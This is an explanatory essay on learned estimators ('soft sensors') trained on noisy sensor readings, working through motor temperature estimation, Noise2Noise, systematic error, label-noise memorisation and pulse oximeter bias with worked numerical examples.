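# Learned estimators trained on noisy sensors and used without them

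## How a model can stand in for a sensor

A soft sensor is software that estimates a quantity from other measurements when nobody is measuring the quantity itself. The idea comes from chemical plants. An operator running a distillation column wants to know the composition of the liquid coming out, but the instrument that measures it is slow and expensive. Thermometers along the column give continuous readings, and temperature is a good guide to composition. So engineers run the instrument alongside the thermometers for a while, fit a model that estimates composition from temperature, and then use it in the instrument's place.

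Four terms describe the parts of the method:

- The target quantity is the true value one wants to know, such as the temperature of a magnet or the power a computer chip draws.
- The teacher sensor is the instrument, or the measuring procedure, whose readings serve as training targets. It is absent when the model is in use.
- The input signals are the other measurements, available both in training and in use.
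- The learned estimator is the model that maps the input signals to the teacher sensor's readings.

A learned estimator is trained on readings of the target quantity, which can differ from the quantity itself. In the motor data behind *Thermal Neural Networks* (2021), for example, the "rotor temperature" is an average over four sensors placed around a single magnet. *Thermal Neural Networks* assumes that this average represents the whole rotor. That may well be a good assumption, but a model trained on the data inherits it even if it is wrong.

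### Recording, training and taking the sensor away

Kirchgässner, Wallscheid and Böcker (2020), in *Data-Driven Permanent Magnet Temperature Estimation in Synchronous Motors with Supervised Machine Learning*, worked with a type of motor used in electric vehicles. Its rotor contains permanent magnets, which overheating can irreversibly demagnetise. A controller that knew the magnet temperature could run the motor close to its limit, but measuring that temperature requires getting a signal off a spinning part, and the known ways of doing so have not reached series production.

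The researchers first mounted a 50 kW motor on a test bench, attached thermocouples to the magnets and sent the readings out by radio. Twice a second they logged the magnet temperature along with the voltage, the current, the motor speed and the temperatures of the coolant and the surrounding air. After 139 hours they had about a million rows. They chose the other signals as inputs because ordinary vehicle drives already provide them.

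A motor takes time to heat up, so its current and speed at a given moment are a poor guide to its temperature. The researchers therefore gave the model four running averages of each signal as additional inputs, each computed by the rule μ_t = (1 − α)μ_{t−1} + αx_t with a different value of α. In this rule, x_t is the latest reading, μ_t is the running average, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old readings lose weight. The averages give the model some record of how hard the motor has been working.

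During training, the model produces an estimate for each row, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average squared difference between the estimate and the thermocouple reading. With enough data, this pushes the estimate towards the average reading for each combination of input signals. Kirchgässner and colleagues tried several kinds of model and tested each on seven hours of recordings kept out of training. Plain linear regression, with 109 parameters, had a root-mean-square error of about 1.8 °C, and a convolutional neural network with 67,000 parameters had an error of about 1.2 °C. Both errors are measured against the thermocouple's readings, because the test bench had no other reference.

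The proposed last step is to put the fitted model into a vehicle's controller, where it would estimate temperature from the same input signals without the magnet sensor. The seven test hours came from the same motor as the training data, and Kirchgässner and colleagues call it an open question how well such models work on other motors, even those from the same manufacturer. More recently, *Parallelizable Complex Neural Dynamics Models for PMSM Temperature Estimation with Hardware Acceleration* (2025) describes a network that estimates stator and magnet temperatures over sessions of several hours.

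Chemical plants follow much the same procedure with messier data. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) describe the usual practice in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*. Engineers pick input signals that they have physical reasons to think relevant, delete outliers and gaps, and discard every row without a reading of the target. They try a linear model first. If it does well on held-out data, they run it in the plant alongside the laboratory measurements for a while before letting it control anything. Discarding the unmatched rows leaves little training data, because plants typically sample a quality variable once per eight-hour shift or once a day. One sample per shift gives about 1,100 training pairs in a year, compared with the million that the motor bench produced in 139 hours.

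### Why the sensor goes away

The usual reason to replace a sensor with a model is cost. Joseph (1999), in *A Tutorial on Inferential Control and its Applications*, gives the example of gas chromatographs, which typically measure composition on distillation columns. They are expensive and hard to maintain and calibrate. They are also slow, because they have to purge the sample line and heat the sample before each measurement. Potts, Hackney and Leontidis (2023), in *Tabular Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Gas Turbine Emissions*, describe a similar problem with the analysers that measure pollutants in turbine exhaust. These analysers need daily maintenance to keep their readings from drifting, and they do not always get it.

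The delay between measurements can matter more than their cost. *Soft sensors win hard jobs* (Chemical Processing, 2006) describes a German fatty alcohol plant where chromatographs gave a value every 15 to 20 minutes, which the engineer in charge of process control thought was too seldom. An Australian alumina refinery got moisture measurements from its laboratory twice a day. Both plants installed soft sensors to supply values between measurements.

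Other sensors cannot last for long where they are needed. An instrument in a corrosive gas may work just long enough to collect training data. Sometimes only one machine has the sensor. A manufacturer can fit a prototype engine with a full set of instruments, train a model on the data, and build the production engines with far fewer instruments. In the early 1990s Eastman Chemical did something similar with its boilers in Arkansas. The company parked a trailer of emissions analysers at the site for five days, ran the boilers over a wide range of loads, and fitted a neural network to the results.

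These cases differ in how completely the model replaces the sensor. At a polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, soft sensors cut the number of laboratory samples by 75%, according to one of the plant's engineers. The plant can still check the model against the remaining samples, but there is no equivalent check for a motor in a customer's car.

### Names and history

Engineers use "soft sensor", "virtual sensor" and "inferential sensor" more or less interchangeably. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021), for instance, uses the phrase "inferential (or soft) sensors". A soft sensor that estimates a pollutant is called a "predictive emissions monitoring system", or PEMS.

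The practice grew out of process control, the automatic regulation of industrial plants. *Techniques of Model-Based Control* traces the use of secondary measurements for control to preliminary work by Weber and Brosilow in 1972. In 1978, Joseph and Brosilow published methods for estimating the product composition of a simulated distillation column from other measurements. The word "soft-sensor" was in use by 1989, when *Soft-sensors in industrial process control* (Morris, Montague and Tham) reported two ways to infer slowly sampled outputs from ones sampled more often, with tests at industrial scale. IEEE's overview *Soft Sensors* dates the concept to the 1980s.

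Potts and colleagues write that developers have built predictive emission monitoring systems (PEMS) for gas turbines since 1973. They cite W. Hung's *An Experimentally Verified NOx Emission Model for Gas Turbine Combustors*, a 1975 conference paper. Hung's model was analytical: it simulated how nitrogen oxides form in the combustor, and he checked the result against laboratory and field data. The turbine models of the 1970s thus had the same purpose as a learned estimator but were not trained on measurements. American practice came a little closer to a learned estimator after 1979, when the first federal standards for stationary turbines appeared. *The future of gas turbine compliance monitoring* recounts that operators tested a unit at four loads and then monitored its operating parameters. Where a turbine used water injection to limit nitrogen oxides, the test produced a curve of water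 flow against fuel flow for the operator to follow. According to *PREDICTIVE EMISSION MONITORING SYSTEMS*, the first formal requirements for a PEMS came later, in the permit that Arkansas issued to Eastman.

In their 2009 review, *Data-driven Soft Sensors in the Process Industry*, Kadlec, Gabrys and Strandt described soft sensors as an established alternative to conventional instruments. Research has since moved towards machine learning. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed literature from 2015 to 2023 and found that machine learning accounted for 77% of the data-driven methods. It is harder to tell how much of this research reaches working plants. Of the 534 publications that Lawrence and colleagues sorted by application, 414 used industrial data and only 13 reported an industrial installation. They add that companies may not publish what they install.

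### Physical models, Kalman filters and distillation

The established terms "soft sensor" and "predictive emission monitoring" cover more than learned estimators. Lawrence and colleagues count Kalman filters as soft sensors, and *WS - PEMS* (Rosbo and Jul-Rasmussen, 2026) uses "predictive emission monitoring" for a system built on mass and energy balances. Unlike a learned estimator, which starts from recorded readings, these systems start from known equations.

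A Kalman filter needs equations for how the state of a system changes over time and for how the available measurements depend on that state. At each step, the filter predicts the next state, calculates what the measurements should be if the prediction is right, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the mismatch. The fraction depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurements are. If the equations are good enough, the filter can estimate a temperature that no sensor has ever measured.

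Known equations may also hold outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Lawrence and colleagues warn that a purely data-driven model may not be valid far beyond its training conditions. Within those conditions, it is often more accurate than a physical model. Potts and colleagues compared a chemical kinetics model from Siemens Energy with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on data from a turbine test bed. With all features included, XGBoost's average error on nitrogen oxides was about a seventh of the physical model's. But they drew the training and test rows at random from the same test-bed data, so the comparison favours the learned model and is weak evidence of how either would perform on an ageing turbine in the field.

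The motor results were closer. A hand-designed thermal model with 46 parameters had a root-mean-square error of about 2.4 °C, worse than linear regression, but its largest error (6.5 °C) was the smallest of all the models that Kirchgässner and colleagues compared. For a device meant to prevent overheating, the largest error may matter most. Learned and physical models also overlap. The running averages in the learned motor models have the same mathematical form as the heat-storage terms in a thermal model, and many engineers build hybrids in which a learned component corrects the errors of a physical one.

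In machine learning, "distillation" means training one model, usually a small one, to reproduce the outputs of another, usually a large one. This resembles training an estimator on a sensor's readings, with a teacher model in place of the sensor. But developers can query the teacher model on any input at any time, whereas they can't go back for a reading that a sensor missed. They can also give the small model the same input as the teacher, so a perfect copy is possible, at least in principle. A thermocouple on a magnet may pick up heat that the current and the speed don't account for, in which case no function of the input signals can match its readings exactly.

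### Random and systematic error

Every real sensor makes errors, and what matters most for a learned estimator is whether they cancel. Random errors average to zero at any given value of the input signals. If the motor returns to the same current, speed and casing temperature a thousand times, random error makes the sensor read somewhat high sometimes and somewhat low at other times, but the average reading is right.

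Systematic error does not average to zero. It can be a constant offset, such as from a miscalibrated thermometer, or an error that appears only under certain conditions. The engineer in Gelsenkirchen described an example of the second kind to Chemical Processing. When his plant switches from one grade of plastic to another, residue of the old grade stays in the sample ports and biases laboratory values for samples taken shortly afterwards. Taking more samples at the same point in the changeover would not remove the bias.

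### The motor example

An invented motor with round numbers makes it possible to follow these errors through the method. The target quantity is the temperature T inside a sealed motor. Over the motor's working life T has a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C. During training a sensor inside the housing gives readings S, where

S = T + 2 + e.

The 2 is a systematic error, meaning that the sensor reads 2 °C too high on average. In the basic version of the example, this error is the same under all conditions. The e is random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 °C.

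The input signals are the current, the speed and the temperature of the casing. T has a variance of 100, the square of its standard deviation, and the three signals together explain 95% of it. If we grouped all moments of the motor's life by identical input signals and averaged the true temperature in each group, those averages would have a variance of 95. The remaining 5 is variation within the groups, from causes that do not affect the three signals. After training, the manufacturer removes the sensor and seals the motor.

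### Quantities inside AI systems

Developers of AI systems also want to know quantities that they cannot conveniently measure while a system is running. They can estimate some of these from signals inside the system. Between its input and output, a neural network computes a series of vectors, or lists of numbers, called hidden states. A probe is a small model, often just a linear regression, that researchers train to estimate some quantity from another model's hidden states. The probe is the learned estimator, and the hidden states replace current and speed as its inputs.

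The available teacher sensors depend on the quantity being estimated. Anyone with access to the hardware can measure a chip's power draw with a meter. The only test for a language model's uncertainty takes a lot of computation, because it requires asking the model the same question several times and checking how much the answers differ in meaning, a measure known as semantic entropy. There is no generally trusted measurement of what a model knows, as distinct from what it writes. In which of these cases can developers rely on a learned estimator's figures?

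## What a model trained on sensor readings learns

A model trained on noisy sensor readings can estimate temperature more accurately than the sensor did. If the sensor's errors are random and there is enough data, the model learns the average true temperature for each combination of input signals.

### Squared error leads to the average reading

Let X be the input signals at a given moment, S the sensor's reading and f(X) the model's estimate. Training adjusts f to minimize the average of (f(X) − S)².

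Suppose we sort the rows into groups with identical input signals. The model has to give the same estimate for every row in a group, because it has no other information. If the model is flexible enough, its estimates can vary freely between groups, so we can find the best estimate for each group separately. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* for a wide class of loss functions (the measures of error that training minimises), assuming a model that can represent any function of its inputs.

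Within one group, call the estimate z. Its average squared error is

E[(z − S)² | X] = z² − 2z·E[S | X] + E[S² | X].

E[S | X] is the conditional expectation of S, the average reading among all cases that share the input signals X. The derivative with respect to z is 2z − 2E[S | X], which is zero when z = E[S | X]. The second derivative is 2, so this is a minimum. For example, if a group contains readings of 58, 61 and 64 °C, the squared errors add up to 18 for an estimate of 61 °C and 21 for an estimate of 60 °C.

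Now substitute S = T + e. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

E[S | X] = E[T | X] + E[e | X].

For random error, the last term is zero at every value of X, so the model learns E[T | X], the average true temperature at that value of X, even though its training data contains no true temperatures. The error has to average to zero at each value of X. If the sensor's errors cancelled over the motor's life but not at full load, the model's estimates at full load would still include the average error there.

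Xie and colleagues also prove a stronger result for squared error. For any model f, good or bad,

E[(f(X) − S)²] = E[(f(X) − E[S | X])²] + C,

where C is the average variance of the readings within a group and does not depend on f. If one model matches the noisy readings better than another, it also matches the averages better, by the same amount. So noisy readings can rank half-trained models as well as finished ones, as long as there are enough of them and the models did not train on them.

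### Absolute error leads to the median

Some engineers minimise the absolute error |f(X) − S| instead, because a few extreme readings affect it less. The best estimate for a group is then the median reading. A slight increase in the estimate raises the error for every reading below it and lowers the error for every reading above it, so the total error is smallest when equal numbers of readings lie on each side.

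If the errors are symmetric, the mean and the median are equal. Otherwise, whether squared or absolute error is better depends on the sensor. Suppose the true temperature is 60 °C and a sensor reads 1 °C low nine times out of ten and 9 °C high the tenth time. Its errors average to zero, so squared error gives the right answer and absolute error gives 59 °C. If the sensor instead reads correctly nine times out of ten and reads 0 °C the tenth time because of a loose connection, squared error gives 54 °C and absolute error gives 60 °C.

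### Noise2Noise

The classic demonstration that noisy targets are good enough comes from image processing. A network that removes noise from photographs is usually trained on pairs of images, one noisy and one clean. *Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the clean image with a second noisy copy of the same scene, with independent noise. The network cannot predict the noise in the second copy, so its error against the targets hardly falls during training. It can learn only the average of the images that the target might have been.

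The main experiment trained two networks on crops from 50,000 photographs with artificial noise added, one using clean targets and the other using noisy ones. It then compared both networks' outputs with the clean originals of three standard sets of test images. Further experiments did much the same with other kinds of noise and with brain scans from which 90% of the frequency samples had been removed. The table gives the results in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better.

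| Type of corruption | Clean targets | Noisy targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 31.63 | 31.61 |
| Poisson noise, the main kind in photographs | 30.59 | 30.57 |
| Missing pixels | 31.85 | 32.02 |
| Undersampled brain scans | 31.77 | 31.74 |

For the photographs, repeating the training from different random starting points changed the scores by 0.02 or 0.03 decibels, so the difference between clean and noisy targets is negligible for Gaussian and Poisson noise. This is strong evidence that the averaging works in practice, because Lehtinen and colleagues could compare the results with the clean originals. But they also generated the noise themselves and knew that it averaged to zero, and nobody can be as sure of that for a thermocouple's errors.

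Another experiment in the same paper compared two ways to collect training data with a total of 2,000 noisy exposures. If averaging 19 exposures gives a clean image, that total covers either 100 scenes, each with one noisy exposure and a clean target, or 1,000 scenes with two noisy exposures each. The network trained on 1,000 scenes did better by several tenths of a decibel. I expect the same on a test bench. With a limited number of readings, it is probably better to cover many operating conditions once than to measure a few very carefully.

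Training on noisy targets gave worse results when data was scarce. With 860 computer-rendered scenes, the network trained on noisy targets scored 0.5 decibels lower than the one trained on clean targets. It needed 4,000 passes through the data to reach the score the other network had reached at 2,000, and the gap between them did not narrow appreciably. Lehtinen and colleagues attributed this to the small number of noise samples. The noisy images also took about 2,000 times less computation to render, so in practice one could make more of them.

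Noise2Noise used absolute error to remove random text printed over photographs, because most pixels keep their original colour and the median is therefore right. Squared error pulled the result towards the average colour of the text. In another test, which replaced pixels with random colours, absolute error worked well until about half the pixels were wrong.

### Nonlinear steps break the equality

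Engineers often transform readings before training, for instance by taking the logarithm of a pollutant concentration that varies widely. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is harmless, because the average of the converted readings equals the converted average. This is not true of a curved function such as the logarithm.

Suppose the true value is 50 and the sensor reads 36 half the time and 64 the other half, so its errors average to zero. An engineer takes the square root of every reading, trains a model on the results, and squares the model's output to return to the original units. The square roots are 6 and 8, the model learns their average, which is 7, and squaring it gives 49. More noise quickly increases this bias, and more data would not reduce it. If the sensor reads 0 half the time and 100 the other half, the square roots are 0 and 10, the model learns 5, and the final estimate is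 25, half the true value.

Tinits and Mann (2025), in *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training*, work out the general case. If g is the function applied to the readings and to the model's output, minimising squared error gives

g⁻¹(E[g(S) | X])

instead of E[S | X]. The difference between E[g(S)] and g(E[S]) is called the Jensen gap. Lehtinen and colleagues had run into it when they compressed the brightness range of their noisy target images, which made the network's output visibly too dark.

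The curved function can also be part of the loss. Many engineers care about percentage errors, so they may divide each error by the reading before squaring it. Tinits and Mann derive the estimate that minimises the average of this loss, which is not the mean. If the readings are 50 and 100 equally often, that estimate is 60, although the mean is 75. The same absolute error counts for more when the reading is low, so the estimate moves towards the low readings.

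A sensor with a maximum reading is nonlinear. If its maximum is 80 °C and the true temperature is 80 °C, random errors of plus and minus 3 °C produce readings of 80 and 77 °C, which average 78.5 °C.

Some transformations are still usable despite these problems. Rendered images contain a few extremely bright pixels that can overwhelm plain squared error, so Tinits and Mann needed to compress the range. They derived bounds on the Jensen gap and used them to find combinations of function and loss that add little bias. With one of these combinations, an existing denoiser trained only on noisy images performed almost as well as the original version trained on clean ones. The size of the gap depends on how noisy the readings are and how sharply the function curves, so anyone who transforms a sensor's readings should check it.

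### When the estimator beats its teacher

Without the 2 °C offset, the sensor reading in the invented motor is S = T + e. With enough data, the estimator outputs the average true temperature for the current input signals, so its error is the difference between the true temperature and that average. This difference has a variance of 5, which gives a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24 °C. The sensor's error has a standard deviation of 3 °C, so the estimator is more accurate than the sensor that supplied its training data.

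The sensor's noise has dropped out of the estimator's error altogether. What remains is the part of the temperature that current, speed and casing temperature do not explain. In general, the estimator beats its teacher if

Var(T | X) < Var(e),

that is, if the variance the inputs leave unexplained is smaller than the sensor's noise variance. In the motor, 5 is less than 9. If the input signals explained 90% of the variance instead of 95%, the unexplained part would be 10, the estimator's error would be 3.16 °C, and the sensor would win.

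The sensor would also be more accurate than the estimator if its error were only 2 °C, even though the estimator would be as good as before. An estimator can therefore be more accurate than the sensor it was trained on just because that sensor is poor. A less accurate sensor is still useful while it is available. Its errors are unrelated to the estimator's, so the best weighted average of the two would have an error of about 1.8 °C, lower than either alone.

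### Estimates are pulled toward the mean

The estimates vary less than the true temperature because averaging removes the variation within each group. The true temperature has a variance of 100, and the estimates have a variance of 95. The estimates are therefore too low, on average, when the motor is unusually hot, and too high when it is unusually cold.

If the temperature and the input signals follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. The covariance between the estimate and the true temperature is 95, the same as the variance of the estimates. Dividing by the variance of T gives a slope of 0.95, so at a true temperature t the average estimate is

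60 + 0.95 (t − 60).

When the true temperature is 80 °C, the average estimate is 79 °C. If the inputs explained only half the variance, the slope would be 0.5 and the average estimate would be 70 °C.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the estimator gives the right average, because the two results average over different moments. The true temperature averages 79 °C over all the moments when the estimator outputs 79 °C, while the estimates average 79 °C over all the moments when the true temperature is 80 °C. Temperatures of 80 °C are unusual for this motor, and some of them come from causes that the input signals do not reflect, so the signals at those moments look like those of a cooler motor.

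A 1 °C pull hardly matters for many purposes, but it matters much more when someone uses the estimates to watch for rare extremes. Suppose the magnets are at risk above 90 °C, three standard deviations above the mean. In 10,000 hours of operation, the Gaussian motor spends about 13.5 hours above that limit. The estimates exceed it for about 10.4 hours if the estimator explains 95% of the variance, and for about seven minutes if it explains 50%.

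The average error can hide this. If the input signals explain 92% of the variance in true temperature, the estimator's root-mean-square error over the motor's whole life is 2.83 °C, slightly better than the sensor's 3 °C. But when the true temperature is 80 °C, the estimator reads 1.6 °C low on average, and with the remaining scatter its root-mean-square error is 3.15 °C. The sensor's error is 3 °C at any temperature. The estimator is therefore more accurate than the sensor most of the time but less accurate when the motor is hot, which is when the controller most needs an accurate estimate.

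Stretching the estimates away from 60 °C can undo the pull, but it works well only when the pull is small and there is little need to correct it. In the Gaussian case, dividing each estimate's distance from 60 °C by 0.95 removes the pull and raises the overall error only from 2.24 to 2.29 °C. When the signals explain half the variance, the same correction, now dividing by 0.5, raises the error from 7.1 to 10 °C, which is no better than ignoring the signals and always answering 60 °C.

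Switching to absolute error does not help, because the mean and median of a Gaussian are the same. A second problem with extremes is that training weights every row equally, so a model that is not flexible enough to fit all conditions will fit the common ones and make large errors in the rare ones.

The same effect appears in images. Lehtinen and colleagues point out that many sharp images are consistent with one low-resolution image, each with its edges in slightly different places. A network trained with squared error outputs their average, which is blurred.

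### Noise in the input signals

Training averages out noise in the teacher sensor but not in the input signals. In a simpler, hypothetical motor, the magnets are always exactly 20 °C hotter than the casing, whose temperature has a mean of 40 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C. If the casing thermometer is perfect and the teacher sensor is noisy, a linear regression with enough data finds the true relationship, in which the magnets are one degree hotter for each extra degree on the casing.

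If the teacher is perfect but the casing thermometer has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the slope falls from 1 to 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, however many rows there are. When the thermometer reads 60 °C, part of that high reading is probably error, and the casing's true temperature averages 56 °C. The model therefore estimates 76 °C for the magnets instead of 80 °C.

The slope of 0.8 is still the best for estimating the temperature from this thermometer. But it doesn't describe the physical relationship between casing and magnets, and it depends on how noisy the thermometer is. Noisier inputs explain less of the variance in the target quantity, which makes the estimator less accurate and pulls its estimates more strongly toward the mean. If the manufacturer later fitted a less noisy thermometer, the old model's estimates would be too close to the mean.

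Noise2Noise uses noisy images as inputs as well as targets. As Xie and colleagues show, its network learns the average of the clean images that could lie behind the noisy input, rather than the exact clean image, and a network trained on clean targets learns the same average. Their proof requires the noise in the target to be independent of the noise in the input. If electrical interference from the motor disturbed the thermocouple and the casing thermometer at the same moments, the thermocouple's errors would no longer average to zero at a given casing reading, and the model would learn some of them.

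### Memorised noise

The discussion so far assumed plenty of data. With only N readings at the same input signals, the random errors do not cancel exactly. Lehtinen and colleagues show in an appendix that the remaining variance is the noise variance divided by N. For the motor, a hundred readings reduce the sensor's typical random error from 3 °C to 0.3 °C.

That calculation is valid only if the errors are independent. If thermocouple errors on the real test-bench motor typically lasted a minute, 120 consecutive rows would share one error, and the million rows would contain only about 8,300 independent errors.

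In real data, hardly any two rows have identical input signals, so the model has to average over rows that are merely similar. A linear regression with 109 parameters does this automatically, because it cannot reproduce a million separate errors. A large neural network may be able to memorise the training readings, reproducing them almost exactly, noise included. In the extreme case, a model would answer with the reading from the most similar training row. For our motor, its error variance on new data would be 19, the sum of the unexplained variation in the new case (5), the unexplained variation in the training case (5) and the sensor noise in the training reading (9). The error would be 4.4 °C, which is nearly double the 2.24 °C that averaging achieves and larger than the sensor's own error.

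In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) tracked this process in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The training labels correspond to the teacher sensor. They replaced a fraction of these labels with randomly chosen wrong ones and trained the network for 200 passes through the data. The table shows its accuracy on new images with correct labels.

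| Wrong training labels | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At its best point in training, the network is far more accurate than the labels it learns from. When 80% of the labels are wrong, it still classifies 86% of new images correctly. This is possible because the wrong labels are spread over nine digits, so the right label, at 20%, is more than twice as common as any single wrong one, and the network picks the most probable label. By the end of training, the network has lost most of this advantage and is about as accurate as its labels.

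Accuracy peaked after three to six passes, and memorisation started around the tenth to twelfth. Stopping early therefore prevents most of the damage, but the training error is a poor guide to when to stop. Baygorrea and Gomes found that stopping once the training error levelled off, or not stopping at all, left accuracy 12 to 66 percentage points lower than stopping at the best time. They identified that time using correct labels, which a developer with only a noisy sensor doesn't have. For squared error, the developer can instead use noisy readings kept out of training to tell when the estimates stop improving, because the constant C is the same for every model.

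Another remedy is to penalise memorisation directly. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests such a penalty on an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. The penalty lowered the classifier's accuracy on the wrongly labelled training images, while its accuracy on the correctly labelled ones stayed high. Accuracy on new images peaked at a penalty strength where this difference was especially clear.

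### What probes recover from a network that has memorised

Memorisation may not erase everything the network learned before it. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on partly wrong labels until most of the classifiers fitted them almost perfectly, then trained probes on the hidden states using the same labels. For each label, the probe finds the main directions in which the hidden states of the training images with that label vary. It then assigns a new image to the label whose directions fit it best.

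A network trained on handwritten digits with about 72% of the labels changed classified 34% of new digits correctly, while a probe on its later layers classified more than 80% correctly. For a different network trained on pictures of clothing, the figures were 25% and about 75%. So the hidden states still contained information that the network no longer used in its output. But the probe mostly made up for training the network for too long. The digit network would have scored over 90% if its training had been stopped early.

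In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), Ketha and Ramaswamy tracked the probes throughout training. In most of the networks, the probe's accuracy rose with the network's, peaked at about the same time, and then fell less. They also built a linear version of the probe and copied its weights into the network's final layer. In most cases, this made the network more accurate on new images without further training.

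It is less clear how much of the probes' success comes from what the networks learned. Ketha and Ramaswamy also tested their original probe on untrained networks with random weights. At the highest level of label noise short of complete randomisation, it was more accurate on the untrained digit network than on the trained one. A probe that summarises thousands of images per label averages out much of the label noise by itself, so its accuracy there is weak evidence that the trained network retained the correct labels.

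The results also depend on the type of probe. Researchers often use logistic regression, a linear classifier fitted by minimising its error on the training labels. In most of the networks, logistic regression on at least one or two layers lost accuracy largely as the network did, and on many layers it was less accurate than the two special probes. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that this is because logistic regression, like the network, is trained to fit the wrong labels, but they have not tested this explanation. They also did not test transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

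## Which sensor errors the estimator keeps

With enough data, the sensor's random error averages out of the estimates, but its systematic error stays in them.

Write the sensor's reading as

S = T + b + e,

where b is the systematic error, constant or not, and e is the random error. Since e averages to zero, the estimator converges to

E[S | X] = E[T | X] + E[b | X].

The last term is the average systematic error for the current input signals, and the estimator adds it to every estimate it makes from those signals.

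The rest of the estimator's error comes from the variation in temperature that the signals leave unexplained. It averages to zero within each group of identical signals, while E[b | X] is the same throughout the group. The cross term therefore vanishes when we square the total error and average it, and the mean squared error is

E[Var(T | X)] + E[(E[b | X])²].

In the invented motor, the input signals leave a variance of 5 unexplained. The sensor's random error has a variance of 9, and it also reads 2 °C high under all conditions. This offset raises the estimator's total error from 2.24 to √(5 + 4) = 3.0 °C, which is still lower than the sensor's error of √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.6 °C. With an offset of 10 °C, the errors would be 10.2 and 10.4 °C, and the estimator's advantage would hardly matter.

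More data would not remove the sensor's offset from the estimates. The estimator's total error is about 3.02 °C with 100 readings for each combination of input signals and 3.00 °C with 10,000. Engineers also cannot detect the offset by comparing the estimates with new readings from the same sensor, because both contain it. The typical difference is 3.7 °C whether the offset is 0, 2 or 20 °C.

### Kinds of systematic error

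The table applies the formula to seven common faults, using the motor as the example.

| Kind of error | Example | What the estimator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | The sensor reads 2 °C high | Estimates are 2 °C high everywhere |
| Wrong scale | The sensor reads 63 °C at 60 °C and 84 °C at 80 °C | Estimates are 5% high |
| Saturation | The sensor cannot read above 80 °C | Estimates stop at 80 °C |
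| Time lag | The sensor takes a minute to respond | Estimates are low while the motor heats up and high while it cools |
| Drift during recording | The sensor is correct at first and 4 °C high by the end | Estimates are 2 °C high, if the engineers spread all conditions evenly over the recording |
| Fault under recognisable conditions | Interference adds 5 °C at high speed | Estimates are 5 °C high at high speed |
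| Differences between sensor units | Each unit has its own offset, typically 2 °C | With one unit, estimates keep its offset; with 25 units, typically 0.4 °C remains |

Saturation is especially dangerous in a device meant to prevent overheating. If a sensor's readings never exceed 80 °C, their average can't either, so a flexible model trained on them will estimate 80 °C for magnets at 95 °C. A linear regression can predict temperatures above 80 °C, but the capped readings flatten its slope.

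The estimator learns the errors caused by a sensor's time lag. If the temperature rises by 3 °C a minute, a sensor with a one-minute lag reads about 3 °C low, and it reads about 3 °C high when the temperature falls at the same rate. These errors add up to zero over a full cycle, but the running averages of current and speed differ between heating and cooling, so the estimator learns a separate error for each. Engineers who know the lag can remove most of this error by shifting the readings back in time before training.

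The order of the tests determines what the estimator learns from drift. If the engineers run light loads in the first week and heavy loads in the last, the estimator will be about right at light loads and almost 4 °C high at heavy ones. Nothing in the data distinguishes this error from a motor that really runs hotter under load. If they run the loads in random order, the drift becomes a constant offset of 2 °C plus some variation that averages out.

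Training on many units reduces the effect of their individual sensor offsets only if the offsets are independent and the input signals cannot be used to identify the unit. If independent offsets are typically 2 °C, the average over 25 units is typically off by 2/√25 = 0.4 °C. But if the factory calibrated the whole batch against a faulty standard, all the units share that error and averaging does not remove it. If each sensor sits in its own motor and the motors draw slightly different currents, a flexible model may learn to recognise each motor and reproduce its sensor's offset.

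### Better inputs can make the estimates worse

The harm from an intermittent fault depends on whether the input signals can predict it. Suppose a loose connector makes the motor's sensor read 20 °C low in 10% of the rows, and the sensor has no other systematic error. If the fault occurs at random, the estimator learns its average effect and always reads 2 °C low. Its total error is √(5 + 4) = 3.0 °C.

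Now suppose vibration causes the fault, and the engineers add a vibration signal to the inputs. The signal contains no information about temperature, but it shows exactly when the connector fails. The estimator is now correct in 90% of cases and reads 20 °C low in the other 10%, so its total error is √(5 + 0.1 × 400) ≈ 6.7 °C.

Adding the vibration signal reduces the typical difference between the estimates and new sensor readings from 7.1 to 3.7 °C, because the estimator now predicts both the temperature and the fault. The engineers have no other measure of accuracy, so the signal looks like an improvement, and anyone choosing inputs by how well they predict the readings would keep it. An engineer who knew about the connector would instead use the signal to find and delete the faulty rows.

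### Pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters are a real example of sensors whose error depends on conditions. An oximeter estimates the share of haemoglobin that carries oxygen by measuring how the blood absorbs red and infrared light. Skin pigment affects the measurement, and the device tends to read too high in patients with darker skin. Hospitals have reference measurements from laboratory analysis of arterial blood samples.

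*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) reports that oximeters read 1.71 percentage points too high on average across all patients, 2.60 points too high in Black patients and 2.47 in Asian patients. The error is smaller at low readings for all groups, but the difference between Black and White patients is larger there, at about 1.7 points. Subtracting one fixed number for each group would therefore leave some of the error. Among hospitalised children, *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports average errors of 4.3 points for Black patients and 3.5 for White patients.

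A pulse oximeter's errors are dangerous when they make a patient who is short of oxygen look well. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* reports this "hidden hypoxemia" in 6.8% of Black patients and 4.9% of White patients.

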